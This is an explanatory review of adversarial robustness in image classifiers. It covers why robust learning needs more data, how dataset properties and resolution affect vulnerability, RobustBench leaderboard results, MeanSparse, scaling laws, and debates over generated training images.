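A training set large enough for good clean accuracy may be too small for robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each image is a list of d values:

x = y · θ + noise

Here y is the label and θ is a fixed list of numbers, each typically about 1 in size, that the learner doesn't know. The noise is Gaussian and independent for each value, with typical size σ. The classes are therefore two round clouds centred on θ and −θ. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow with the fourth root of d, which keeps the ordinary task easy enough to learn from one example.

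With d = 3,072, as on CIFAR-10, and σ = 4.8, the noise in each value is nearly five times the signal, so a single value is almost useless for predicting the class. But the learner can use one labelled example as its estimate of θ, multiply it value by value with a new image, and add up the products. For a new image of the same class, the sum has a mean of about 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 1,300, so it has the wrong sign only about 1% of the time. The errors in the estimate mostly cancel because they point in random directions.

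An attacker can make those errors add up instead. The absolute values of the estimate's entries total about 12,000, so moving every value in the image by ε against the sign of the matching entry lowers the sum by about 12,000ε. At ε = 0.25, the sum falls by about 3,000, and the classifier gets roughly half the images wrong. Averaging several examples makes the estimate more accurate. By the same arithmetic, reducing the robust error to 1% takes about 5 examples at ε = 0.25, 13 at 0.5 and 41 at 0.75.

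A better algorithm cannot avoid the problem. After one example, the best possible estimate of θ has entries with a typical size of 0.2, and the largest of the 3,072 is usually about 0.75. An attacker with a budget of 1 can nearly always subtract the whole estimate from an image, which leaves the learner with no information about its class. By the theorem, every algorithm therefore has an expected robust error of at least 49.8%. One example isn't enough to find a robust classifier, although one exists. Someone who knew θ could still classify almost every image correctly at this budget by relying on the entries larger than 1.

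For any d, the number of examples n that robust learning requires lies between two bounds:

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. Ordinary learning still needs only one example. For a fixed ε, the requirement therefore grows roughly with the square root of the dimension. A 224×224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the upper bound is seven times higher.

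The model cannot predict how many photographs a real dataset needs, because it has only two classes, each a single pattern plus noise. In real photographs, a cat can appear in any position, and neighbouring pixels are usually similar. The model's clouds also overlap slightly, but the result doesn't depend on this. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that even when there is a clear gap between the classes, a robust linear classifier needs a number of examples proportional to d.

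Experiments on real images support the basic claim. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and tested them with PGD-20. Reaching a given accuracy took significantly more images for robust classification than for ordinary classification. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These experiments changed the amount of data while keeping the classes and resolution the same, so they are better evidence about the effect of training-set size than any comparison between datasets. The gains from adding extra training images to CIFAR-10 also support the claim.

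### Why MNIST is an exception

Robust learning sometimes takes few examples even in high dimensions. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every value is either −1 or +1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds every value to the nearer of −1 and +1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it can learn to be robust from a single example.

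MNIST images are nearly black and white, so thresholding their pixels can undo an attack's changes. At the usual perturbation limit of ε = 0.3, a black pixel can rise no higher than 0.3 and a white one can fall no lower than 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 restores both. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds, the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. Even without adversarial training, the thresholds gave nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. They made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where colour values are spread over the whole range.

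*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares MNIST and CIFAR-10 using the same three network designs. The networks trained on MNIST were more robust at every stage of training examined, except for one tie after the first epoch. Network design therefore doesn't explain the difference in robustness, but the datasets differ in much more than colour.

### How close the classes are

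Risse and colleagues' measurements suggested that the usual CIFAR-10 budget is too small to make images of different classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. They shrank the Restricted ImageNet images to 64×64 pixels.

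The table shows the ℓ∞ distance between the closest two training images from different classes. The last two columns give the accuracy of PGD-trained networks under PGD-10 at the budget shown. The MNIST figures are for the larger of two networks.

| Dataset | Closest pair | Budget | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 99.95% | 98.03% |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 79.91% | 54.17% |
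| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 90.48% | 82.25% |

In every case, the closest pair of images from different classes is more than twice the attack budget apart, so an attacker cannot move both images to the same point. Before measuring, Yang and colleagues removed a handful of images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. The distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger than those in the table. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 distances are somewhat shorter than those Risse and colleagues found, as one would expect from larger samples.

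If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is correct after any change smaller than r, because the altered image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others. On CIFAR-10, half the measured distance between classes is 0.106, or 27/255, which is over three times the largest change usually allowed.

This rule proves that a good classifier exists, but it can't be used to build one because it requires knowing every possible image of each class. The measurements also cover only images in the datasets, so closer pairs may exist outside them. Yang and colleagues argue that such pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

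They also checked whether ordinary network designs could represent such a classifier, by deliberately training them on the test images. Robust accuracy on those images reached 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Memorising 10,000 answers is much easier than learning a general rule, but the result shows that a WideResNet has enough capacity to separate the CIFAR-10 test images robustly. Low robust accuracy on them must therefore come from what the network learns from the training set.

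The gap between training and test images in the table points to the same problem. The CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. Robust overfitting late in training probably widened this gap.

Yang and colleagues tried to close the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, dropout reduced the gap for PGD training from 25.7 points to 6.5, but robust accuracy on test images rose by only 3.7 points. Most of the reduction came from lower robust accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 48.58% to 52.32%, but slightly lowered that of plain PGD training.

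The distance between the closest pair is a poor measure of difficulty. SVHN's closest pair is less than half as far apart as CIFAR-10's, yet the SVHN network was about 11 points more robust on test images at the same budget. A single unusual pair can determine this distance, while robust accuracy depends on all the images. Pixel distance also doesn't measure how complicated a boundary the network must learn. Two photographs of the same dog in different positions can be further apart than photographs of a dog and a cat against similar backgrounds.

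### More classes and more near rivals

An image is robust only if the attacker cannot reach any of the wrong classes. Suppose each wrong class has a 2% chance of being reachable within the perturbation budget, independently of the others. With 9 wrong classes, the probability that the image is robust is 0.98⁹, or about 83%. With 99 wrong classes, it is about 14%.

Real classes are neither independent nor equally similar, so the number of similar classes matters much more than the total number. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five, and one group is five kinds of tree. A picture of an oak therefore has at least four classes it is likely to be mistaken for, and adding a class of lorries would hardly affect robustness on that picture. Similar classes make targeted attacks more effective because the attacker can target each one in a separate run and needs only one run to succeed.

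Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that forcing a particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong answer, and that the difference shrank at higher resolutions. This suggests that, on the networks they tested, many wrong classes are almost as close to an image as the nearest one, which would make the number of classes matter more.

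CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images of the same size, but CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class. Its lower robustness could therefore come from having too little data for each class, not just from having more classes. Training on CIFAR-100 with its 20 superclasses as labels would reduce the number of classes without changing any images. But it would also remove the hardest distinctions, which are between similar classes, so it wouldn't test the effect of class count alone.

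### The argument that resolution matters

An attacker can change more values in an image with more pixels, so the damage FGSM does to a linear model grows with the number of pixels if the average gradient stays the same. But the average gradient may shrink, because a network can use more pixels and rely less on each one.

Some researchers have argued that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable whatever the network does. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) contains one such theorem, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate. Suppose the network assigns less than half of all possible images to a class. An image drawn from that class is then either misclassified already, or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

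1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density the class reaches in the space of possible images. With a fixed average change per pixel, ε grows with the number of pixels. If U stays bounded, the probability approaches 1.

But U does not seem to stay bounded for real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of the smallest box that holds all the images of a class and is aligned with their main directions of variation. They wrote this volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of colour values. On VegSeed, a set of photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96. The volume is so small that the class's density must be enormous, and the theorem's lower bound falls below zero. The estimates depend on thousands of artificially varied copies of each class's images, but λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound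 to be useful.

### The argument that it does not

Enlarging an image adds pixels but no information. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* illustrates this with "big MNIST", which replaces each MNIST pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels. If every MNIST classifier is vulnerable to ℓ2 changes of size ε, every big-MNIST classifier is vulnerable to changes of size bε. Enlarging the image also multiplies the ℓ2 length of any given change by b, so the problem is exactly as hard as before.

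The same reasoning applies to an ℓ∞ budget. A classifier can average each block back into one pixel, and if no pixel in the block changes by more than ε, neither does the average. With b = 2, a big-MNIST image has 3,136 values, almost the same as CIFAR-10's 3,072, but CIFAR-10 was far more vulnerable, so the content of the images must account for the difference.

A trained network may fail to ignore redundant pixels. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) reports that adding grey pixels around MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images made networks more vulnerable. An ideal classifier would ignore the border, so the extra vulnerability comes from what the network learned. The paper also reports that networks trained to distinguish dogs from churches were more vulnerable at higher resolutions, although the estimated number of directions in which the images really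 vary stayed almost constant.

Earlier resizing experiments gave mixed results. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that robustness generally fell as images grew, but also fell under most attacks when images became very small. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) halved and doubled the size of its images. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, undefended networks were nearly always most robust on the smallest images, while defended networks performed about the same at every size.

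### A controlled test of resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, with 192 networks on three datasets. They shrank the same photographs to four sizes and trained each network at a single size. They used PGD to search for the smallest change to each image that fooled the network, then found how much distortion was enough to fool it on 90% of the images.

The table gives this distortion for three adversarially trained networks on VegSeed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report mean squared error. The table shows its square root, which is the typical change to a colour value, in 255ths of the full range.

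| Network | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| EfficientNet | 6.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

All three become easier to fool as resolution rises. CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures and their captions, resizes every image to 224×224 before processing it, so the size of the network's own input cannot explain the trend. An attacker who starts with a larger image can make fine changes as well as the coarse ones possible at 64×64.

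However, the conclusion depends on the measure. For ResNet-50, the ℓ2 length of the whole change rises from about 1.7 at 64×64 to 4.6 at 400×400, so the network trained on larger images would look more robust under a fixed ℓ2 budget. If enlarging the images had worked as it does for big MNIST, the length would have grown 6.25 times, to about 10.8. Higher resolution therefore makes these networks more vulnerable than the redundancy argument predicts, but much less so than the per-pixel figures might suggest.

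The experiment doesn't measure robust accuracy at a fixed ℓ∞ budget, which is the score on most leaderboards. The networks also had ordinary training on other images first, and their adversarial training used the smallest changes that fooled the network rather than a fixed budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the images or from the design of the networks.

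### PathMNIST as a test case

Several fast methods lose almost all their robustness on PathMNIST, although by most of these measures it should be easy, with only nine classes, about 10,000 training images per class and 2,352 colour values per image. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the difficulty to finer textures, shorter distances between classes and unequal class sizes.

They do not measure the distances between classes, and the figure they cite for those distances shows sample images and the perturbations added to them. The texture claim is also based on how the images look, although it fits the finding by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues that fragile features can trigger catastrophic overfitting.

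Unequal class sizes explain some failures but not the most important ones. In six of the ten settings that Teymourian and colleagues tried, networks trained with the AAER penalty learned to give every image the most common label, as some of the TRADES networks did. By contrast, the network trained with N-FGSM still correctly classified 75% of unaltered images and 55% of images attacked with FGSM, but almost none of those attacked with AutoAttack.

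N-FGSM worked well on TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images with even more unequal classes. This is only limited evidence against imbalance as the cause, because the TissueMNIST budget was just 3/255. SORA's attack steps changed often on PathMNIST, which suggests a curved loss. They also changed often on ImageNet-100, whose classes are equal in size, so this kind of curvature can occur without imbalance.

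PGD-10 training gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST than on CIFAR-10, and a larger share of correct answers stayed correct under the attack, 65% compared with 58%. PathMNIST seems to be difficult mainly for training with one-step attacks, so calling it a harder dataset in general is misleading.

Other results in the appendices support this reading. Vision transformers trained with plain FGSM collapsed on PathMNIST but not on CIFAR-10. On PathMNIST, one scored 82.40% under FGSM and 8.02% under AutoAttack, while two-step PGD training gave 43.09%. Quadrupling ELLE's usual curvature penalty raised its accuracy under PGD-10 from 40.52% to 43.08% on PathMNIST, but lowered it from 45.10% to 44.27% on CIFAR-10.

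These results point to a curved loss as the most likely immediate cause of the failures, but they do not show which property of the images makes the loss curved. The training recipe also differed in its learning-rate schedule and in using random rotations instead of random crops. Blurring the images would test whether texture contributes, and using equal numbers of images from each class would test whether class imbalance does.

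### Causes that remain entangled

CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet both have 500 training images per class, so the number of images per class cannot explain the lower robustness on Tiny-ImageNet. But Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes, and its images have four times as many pixels. Pan and Yao's benchmark also uses a slightly different network for Tiny-ImageNet, though its other settings are the same for both datasets.

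CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 have the same number of classes. In the table of SORA results, ImageNet-100 has more than twice as many training images per class and higher clean accuracy than CIFAR-100, but lower robust accuracy. This is consistent with higher resolution reducing robustness under an ℓ∞ budget. However, the ImageNet-100 result comes from one run with a smaller batch size, and the two datasets have different classes.

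The number of classes and their similarity are the hardest causes to separate, because adding classes usually adds similar ones and often leaves fewer images per class. A better experiment would choose groups of classes from one large dataset, keep the resolution and the number of images per class the same, and compare groups of similar classes with groups of dissimilar ones. Repeating it with 10, 50 and 100 classes would show how much the number of classes matters when their similarity is roughly constant.

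## The most robust models on each dataset

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with networks that had ordinary training. In this July 2026 snapshot, the top network on each of the four leaderboards uses MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies a network after training. The last column of the table gives each network's score without MeanSparse.

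| Dataset and budget | Network | Generated training images | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack without MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.6% | 75.28% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 95.51% | 87.28% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.67% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | – | 78.80% | 62.12% | 59.56% |

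The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and its width relative to a standard design. Swin-L is a large vision transformer. MeanSparse lowers clean accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

The newest network on these leaderboards is from 2024, and they omit some strong results. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a large transformer, ViT-L/2, that reached 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Both scores are slightly below the records, but the model's clean accuracy is 95.76% on CIFAR-10 and 82.45% on CIFAR-100. Most users would probably give up 0.7 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for 7 points of clean accuracy.

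### An older ranking

Wang instead ranks the WideResNet-94-16 without MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10. Wang gives no reason, but the ranks almost certainly come from an older copy of the leaderboard. Wang's top model on CIFAR-100 is the WideResNet-70-16 that Amini and colleagues later improved by two points, so the improved version cannot have been on the list. Wang's CIFAR ranks also match those that Amini and colleagues report from before they added their own entries.

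Wang's paper reports a higher CIFAR-10 score, 76.4%, for the same WideResNet-94-16 with its last layer replaced by one that compares an image's features with typical features for each class. This score comes from the shortened attack on a quarter of the test images, under which the unmodified network scored 74.1%, so it is not a new record. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The typical features depend partly on which other images the network processes in the same batch, and Wang acknowledges that the design hides gradients. Wang therefore also attacked substitute networks with usable gradients, but an adaptive attack by outside researchers would be a better test.

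### Whether MeanSparse adds real robustness

MeanSparse removes small variations inside the network. For each channel, it measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations over the training set. It then changes each activation a as follows:

- if a is within ασ of μ, replace it with μ
- otherwise, leave it unchanged

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.2. Every value from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4, so an attack that moves an activation from 0.45 to 0.55 has no effect. Amini and colleagues argue that values near the mean are common and carry little information about the class, so the network loses little by ignoring them.

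The replacement also has zero slope inside that band, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients. They offer two pieces of evidence that the gain is real, both from a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With α = 0.2, accuracy under the black-box Square Attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30%, so the improvement is not limited to gradient attacks. But Square Attack is much weaker than gradient attacks on this network, so this result provides little information about the images that only a gradient attack can break.

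The other evidence comes from an adaptive attack, a version of PGD-50 that penalizes activation changes MeanSparse would block. It lowered accuracy by at most 0.33 points more than ordinary PGD-50 did.

| α | PGD-50 | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| No MeanSparse | 51.56% | 51.56% |
| 0.20 | 53.89% | 53.56% |
| 0.35 | 55.50% | 55.26% |

This attack avoids the blocked activations but still computes its gradients through the blocking step. Two other attacks seem more likely to succeed. One would ignore that step when computing gradients, the method that defeated many earlier defences. The other would run AutoAttack on the original network and try the resulting images on the MeanSparse version. The two networks have identical weights, so many of those images should fool both.

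Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks on RobustBench entries, but Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack alone and would not reflect a successful adaptive attack. The constraint relaxation attack lowered the score of the WideResNet-94-16 without MeanSparse by only about 0.1 points. The scores without MeanSparse are therefore safer estimates of robustness than the records. By those scores, ViT-L/2 leads on both CIFAR datasets under ℓ∞.

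### More images and longer training

Generated images account for much of the progress on CIFAR-10. The first three networks in the next table are all WideResNet-70-16s, so network size cannot explain the differences between their scores. All scores are for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The first score comes from a copy of the leaderboard in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021).

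| Network | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, by 2021 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million, from a better generator still | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2, 2025 | 50 million, as in 2023 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

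Extra real images also helped. In 2021, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with external data had 65.87% robust accuracy, almost nine points more than the best network trained without it. Pretraining is another way to use outside images. The network from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, which was pretrained on ImageNet, scored almost 11 points higher under AutoAttack than Mądry and colleagues' network, though the training differed in other ways.

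The generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in stages. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of generated images by training a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, on different mixtures of real and generated images. With only the real CIFAR-10 training images, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under PGD-40. With 90% generated images, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. Using only generated images gave nearly the same results, 94.41% and 73.56%.

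This helps explain why transformers did so badly in the comparisons of fast training on CIFAR-10. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also matters. ViT-B/2 reached 75.06% clean accuracy with the standard optimiser for WideResNets and 94.35% with another called Lion. Lion improved a WideResNet's AutoAttack score by only 0.1 points, so it does not by itself explain the transformers' lead.

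Using a larger network raised robust accuracy less than training on more images did. In a 2022 comparison with one million generated images, enlarging a WideResNet from 36 million to 267 million weights raised robust accuracy from 61.51% to 63.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.40% to 33.65% on CIFAR-100. ViT-B/2, which has about a third as many weights as the larger WideResNet, scored 71.31% against the WideResNet's 70.69% after the same number of epochs on images from the same generator.

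Longer training helped ViT-L/2 more, raising its AutoAttack score from 72.17% after 2,000 epochs to about 75% after 10,000. Wu and colleagues kept the last checkpoint rather than the best one, so robust overfitting does not seem to have been a serious problem here, although it lowered the robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' WideResNet by eight points late in training. A large supply of new images makes it harder for a network to memorise its training set.

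In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) use the diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal alongside its generated images. They report that this consistently improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and that the features and the generated images help in different ways.

### Transformers on ImageNet

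Extra data has played little part in progress on ImageNet, where Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 robust networks as using none. The progress has come mostly from better network designs. In the rankings that Amini and colleagues used, Swin-L was second and a modified WideResNet was twelfth. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, was fourth, so the gap is due more to the WideResNet's older design than to convolution itself.

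Before MeanSparse was applied, the modified WideResNet kept 52.24% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and ConvNeXt-L kept 60.28%. Both scores are for one attack, so the full AutoAttack scores may be lower. Swin-L scored 59.56% under AutoAttack.

Pretraining may also help on ImageNet. Wang ranks first a Swin-L trained with MIMIR, which is based on masked image modelling, where a network learns by filling in hidden parts of images. But the entry it competes with is also a Swin-L, so its high rank doesn't show how much of its robustness is due to pretraining and how much to the architecture.

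### Scaling laws for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a network's performance to the resources used to train it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, produced the first ones for adversarial training. They varied:

- the network, using eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights
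- the number of generated images, from 5 million to 100 million
- the quality of those images, using seven generator settings

They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images. Lower is better, and their generators ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image only once. One of their formulas for the loss is

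loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Worse images raise both B and E, so a developer cannot fully make up for a poor generator by producing more images.

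The formula was accurate for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It implies that, with good images, network size and training-set size should grow at about the same rate. If the computing budget grows tenfold, the network should be about 3 times as large and the training set about 3.3 times as large. With the worst images, more of the budget should go to the network.

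By this standard, earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Using the same amount of computation as the 2023 record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and raised the AutoAttack score from 70.69% to 71.59%. They then reached 73.71% by training the WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, counting repeats, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

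They predict that scaling will stop helping at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors of the time.

The ceiling is much less certain than the advice about dividing a budget, because they tested that advice by training new networks. Estimating the ceiling required extending the curve across about nine powers of ten and assuming images better than any generator produced. They also fitted the formula only to WideResNets trained with TRADES. Wu and colleagues' transformer later beat their best network by 1.26 points, using fewer distinct images from a slightly worse generator. That result is well below 90%, so it doesn't contradict the ceiling, but it shows that a different design can give more robustness from poorer data.

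### What people see in the attacked images

Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because the attack has changed what the picture shows. Under AutoAttack, the WideResNet-94-16 misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their research team to classify the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. They also gave the attacked versions to GPT-4, a language model that can process images.

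The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. Each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions than on the originals. If the people had classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

Bartoldson and colleagues then looked for images that no longer matched their labels. They called an image valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, the attack had made one horse look like another animal. Most of the rest did not clearly show any class.

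Removing the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, because its 7,371 correct answers are now out of 9,273 images. The estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Most of the network's errors remain after this correction.

The adjusted score favours the network somewhat, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among its mistakes. Any invalid images to which the network gave the original label still count as successes. The 90.46% figure for people is also not a true measure of human robustness, because it assumes perfect accuracy on three quarters of the images and the attack was designed to fool a network rather than a person. With only three raters from the same team, the match with the predicted ceiling could be a coincidence.

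The study is still a good reason not to treat 100% as the target at 8/255. The invalid images came from attacks on a very robust network. Such attacks may have to alter the visible shape of the object, while an attack on a weak network can succeed with a pattern that means nothing to a person.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report a robust network's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered images, but not the clean accuracy of the same design after ordinary training. Bunzel measures the gap by subtracting the ordinary network's clean accuracy from the robust network's. A negative gap means the robust network is less accurate on unaltered images.

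In the table, "matched" means a comparison between networks with the same or a similar design, and "exact matches" includes only pairs with the same design. The last column compares the robust networks with the most accurate ordinary network on the dataset, whatever its design. All gaps are averages in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Matched gap | Exact matches only | Gap to the best ordinary network |
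|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −7.59 | −7.92 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 | −4.04 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 | −13.96 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −8.52 | −17.88 |

The CIFAR-100 gap of 17.5 points is probably too large. About half of the matches across the four leaderboards use proxies, which are similar designs that Bunzel substituted where no ordinary result was available. For WideResNet-70-16, the proxy is the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The MeanSparse record on CIFAR-100 has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies that the ordinary network scores 95.34%. Bunzel gives the same figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-100 gap seems to have been calculated from a CIFAR-10 result.

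An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would put the record network's gap at under 6 points. The exact matches avoid the apparent error and have an average gap of 13.96 points, but they cover only ten of the 38 networks and may not represent the best ones. CIFAR-100 still has the largest gap among the exact matches.

Comparing robust and ordinary networks of the same design doesn't show how much adversarial training alone reduces clean accuracy, because many robust networks also train on generated images. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, the most robust network has slightly higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network used as its proxy. Its 50 million extra training images are a more likely reason than adversarial training. A fair comparison would require training the ordinary network on the same images.

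The most robust networks still have much lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary ones. Those most robust to ℓ∞ attacks trail by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 21 on CIFAR-100 and 12.2 on ImageNet. A developer who can choose any network design would give up that much clean accuracy for robustness.

### Why the averages do not rank the datasets

The networks in Bunzel's comparison average 53.44% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 32.12% on CIFAR-100 and 46.69% on ImageNet. The attacker's budget on ImageNet is only half as large as on CIFAR-100, so the higher accuracy on ImageNet does not mean that it is the easier dataset.

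In Amini and colleagues' tests, a PGD-trained ResNet-18 without MeanSparse kept 68.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and 49.12% at 8/255, a drop of almost 20 points. If the ImageNet networks lost as much when the attack budget doubled, their average would be about 27%, below the CIFAR-100 average. This is only a rough illustration, since the drop depends on the dataset and the network.

The ImageNet leaderboard also includes large transformers and modern convolutional networks, while many CIFAR-100 entries are WideResNet-28-10s or the much smaller PreActResNet-18s. An average over a leaderboard also depends on which networks researchers chose to submit. Teymourian and colleagues' results with SORA are a better guide because they compare CIFAR-100 with 100 ImageNet classes using the same budget and nearly the same network design. Robust accuracy was lower on the ImageNet classes.

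### Whether generated images inflate the scores

Training on generated images may inflate CIFAR scores. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) suggest this may be because large sets of generated training images have features very similar to those of the benchmark's test images. A network trained on them may then do well on those test images without being equally robust on other photographs of the same classes.

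Pan and Yao repeat the objection and ban generated images from their benchmark of fast training methods. They argue that a large enough set of generated images blurs the boundary between training and test data. Both worked on the earlier paper, so their agreement is not independent support. The ban is still sensible, because a benchmark of training methods should give every method the same data.

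An earlier paper, *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), sorted 6 million generated images into ten equal groups by how closely they resembled real CIFAR-10 images, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the real training images. The most realistic group gave the best robust accuracy on the test set, up to 4 points higher than the other groups.

Wu and colleagues similarly write that generated images bring the training and test distributions closer together, and they attribute part of Bartoldson and colleagues' success to images that resemble the test data more closely.

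But we would also expect these findings if generated images were simply good training data. Test images are supposed to come from the same distribution as training images, so a better generator will produce images that resemble both. The generators learn from the training images, not the test images, so similarity alone does not show that test set information has leaked. Schmidt and colleagues' work on sample size also gives reason to expect real gains from more data.

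Two experiments could help settle the question. Researchers could remove the generated images closest to the test images, replace them with less similar ones of equal quality, and retrain the network. They could also test the existing networks on newly collected photographs of the same ten classes. If networks trained on generated images lost much more robust accuracy on the new photographs than other networks did, the objection would be right. It applies much less to the ImageNet records, since nearly all the networks there use only the standard training set.
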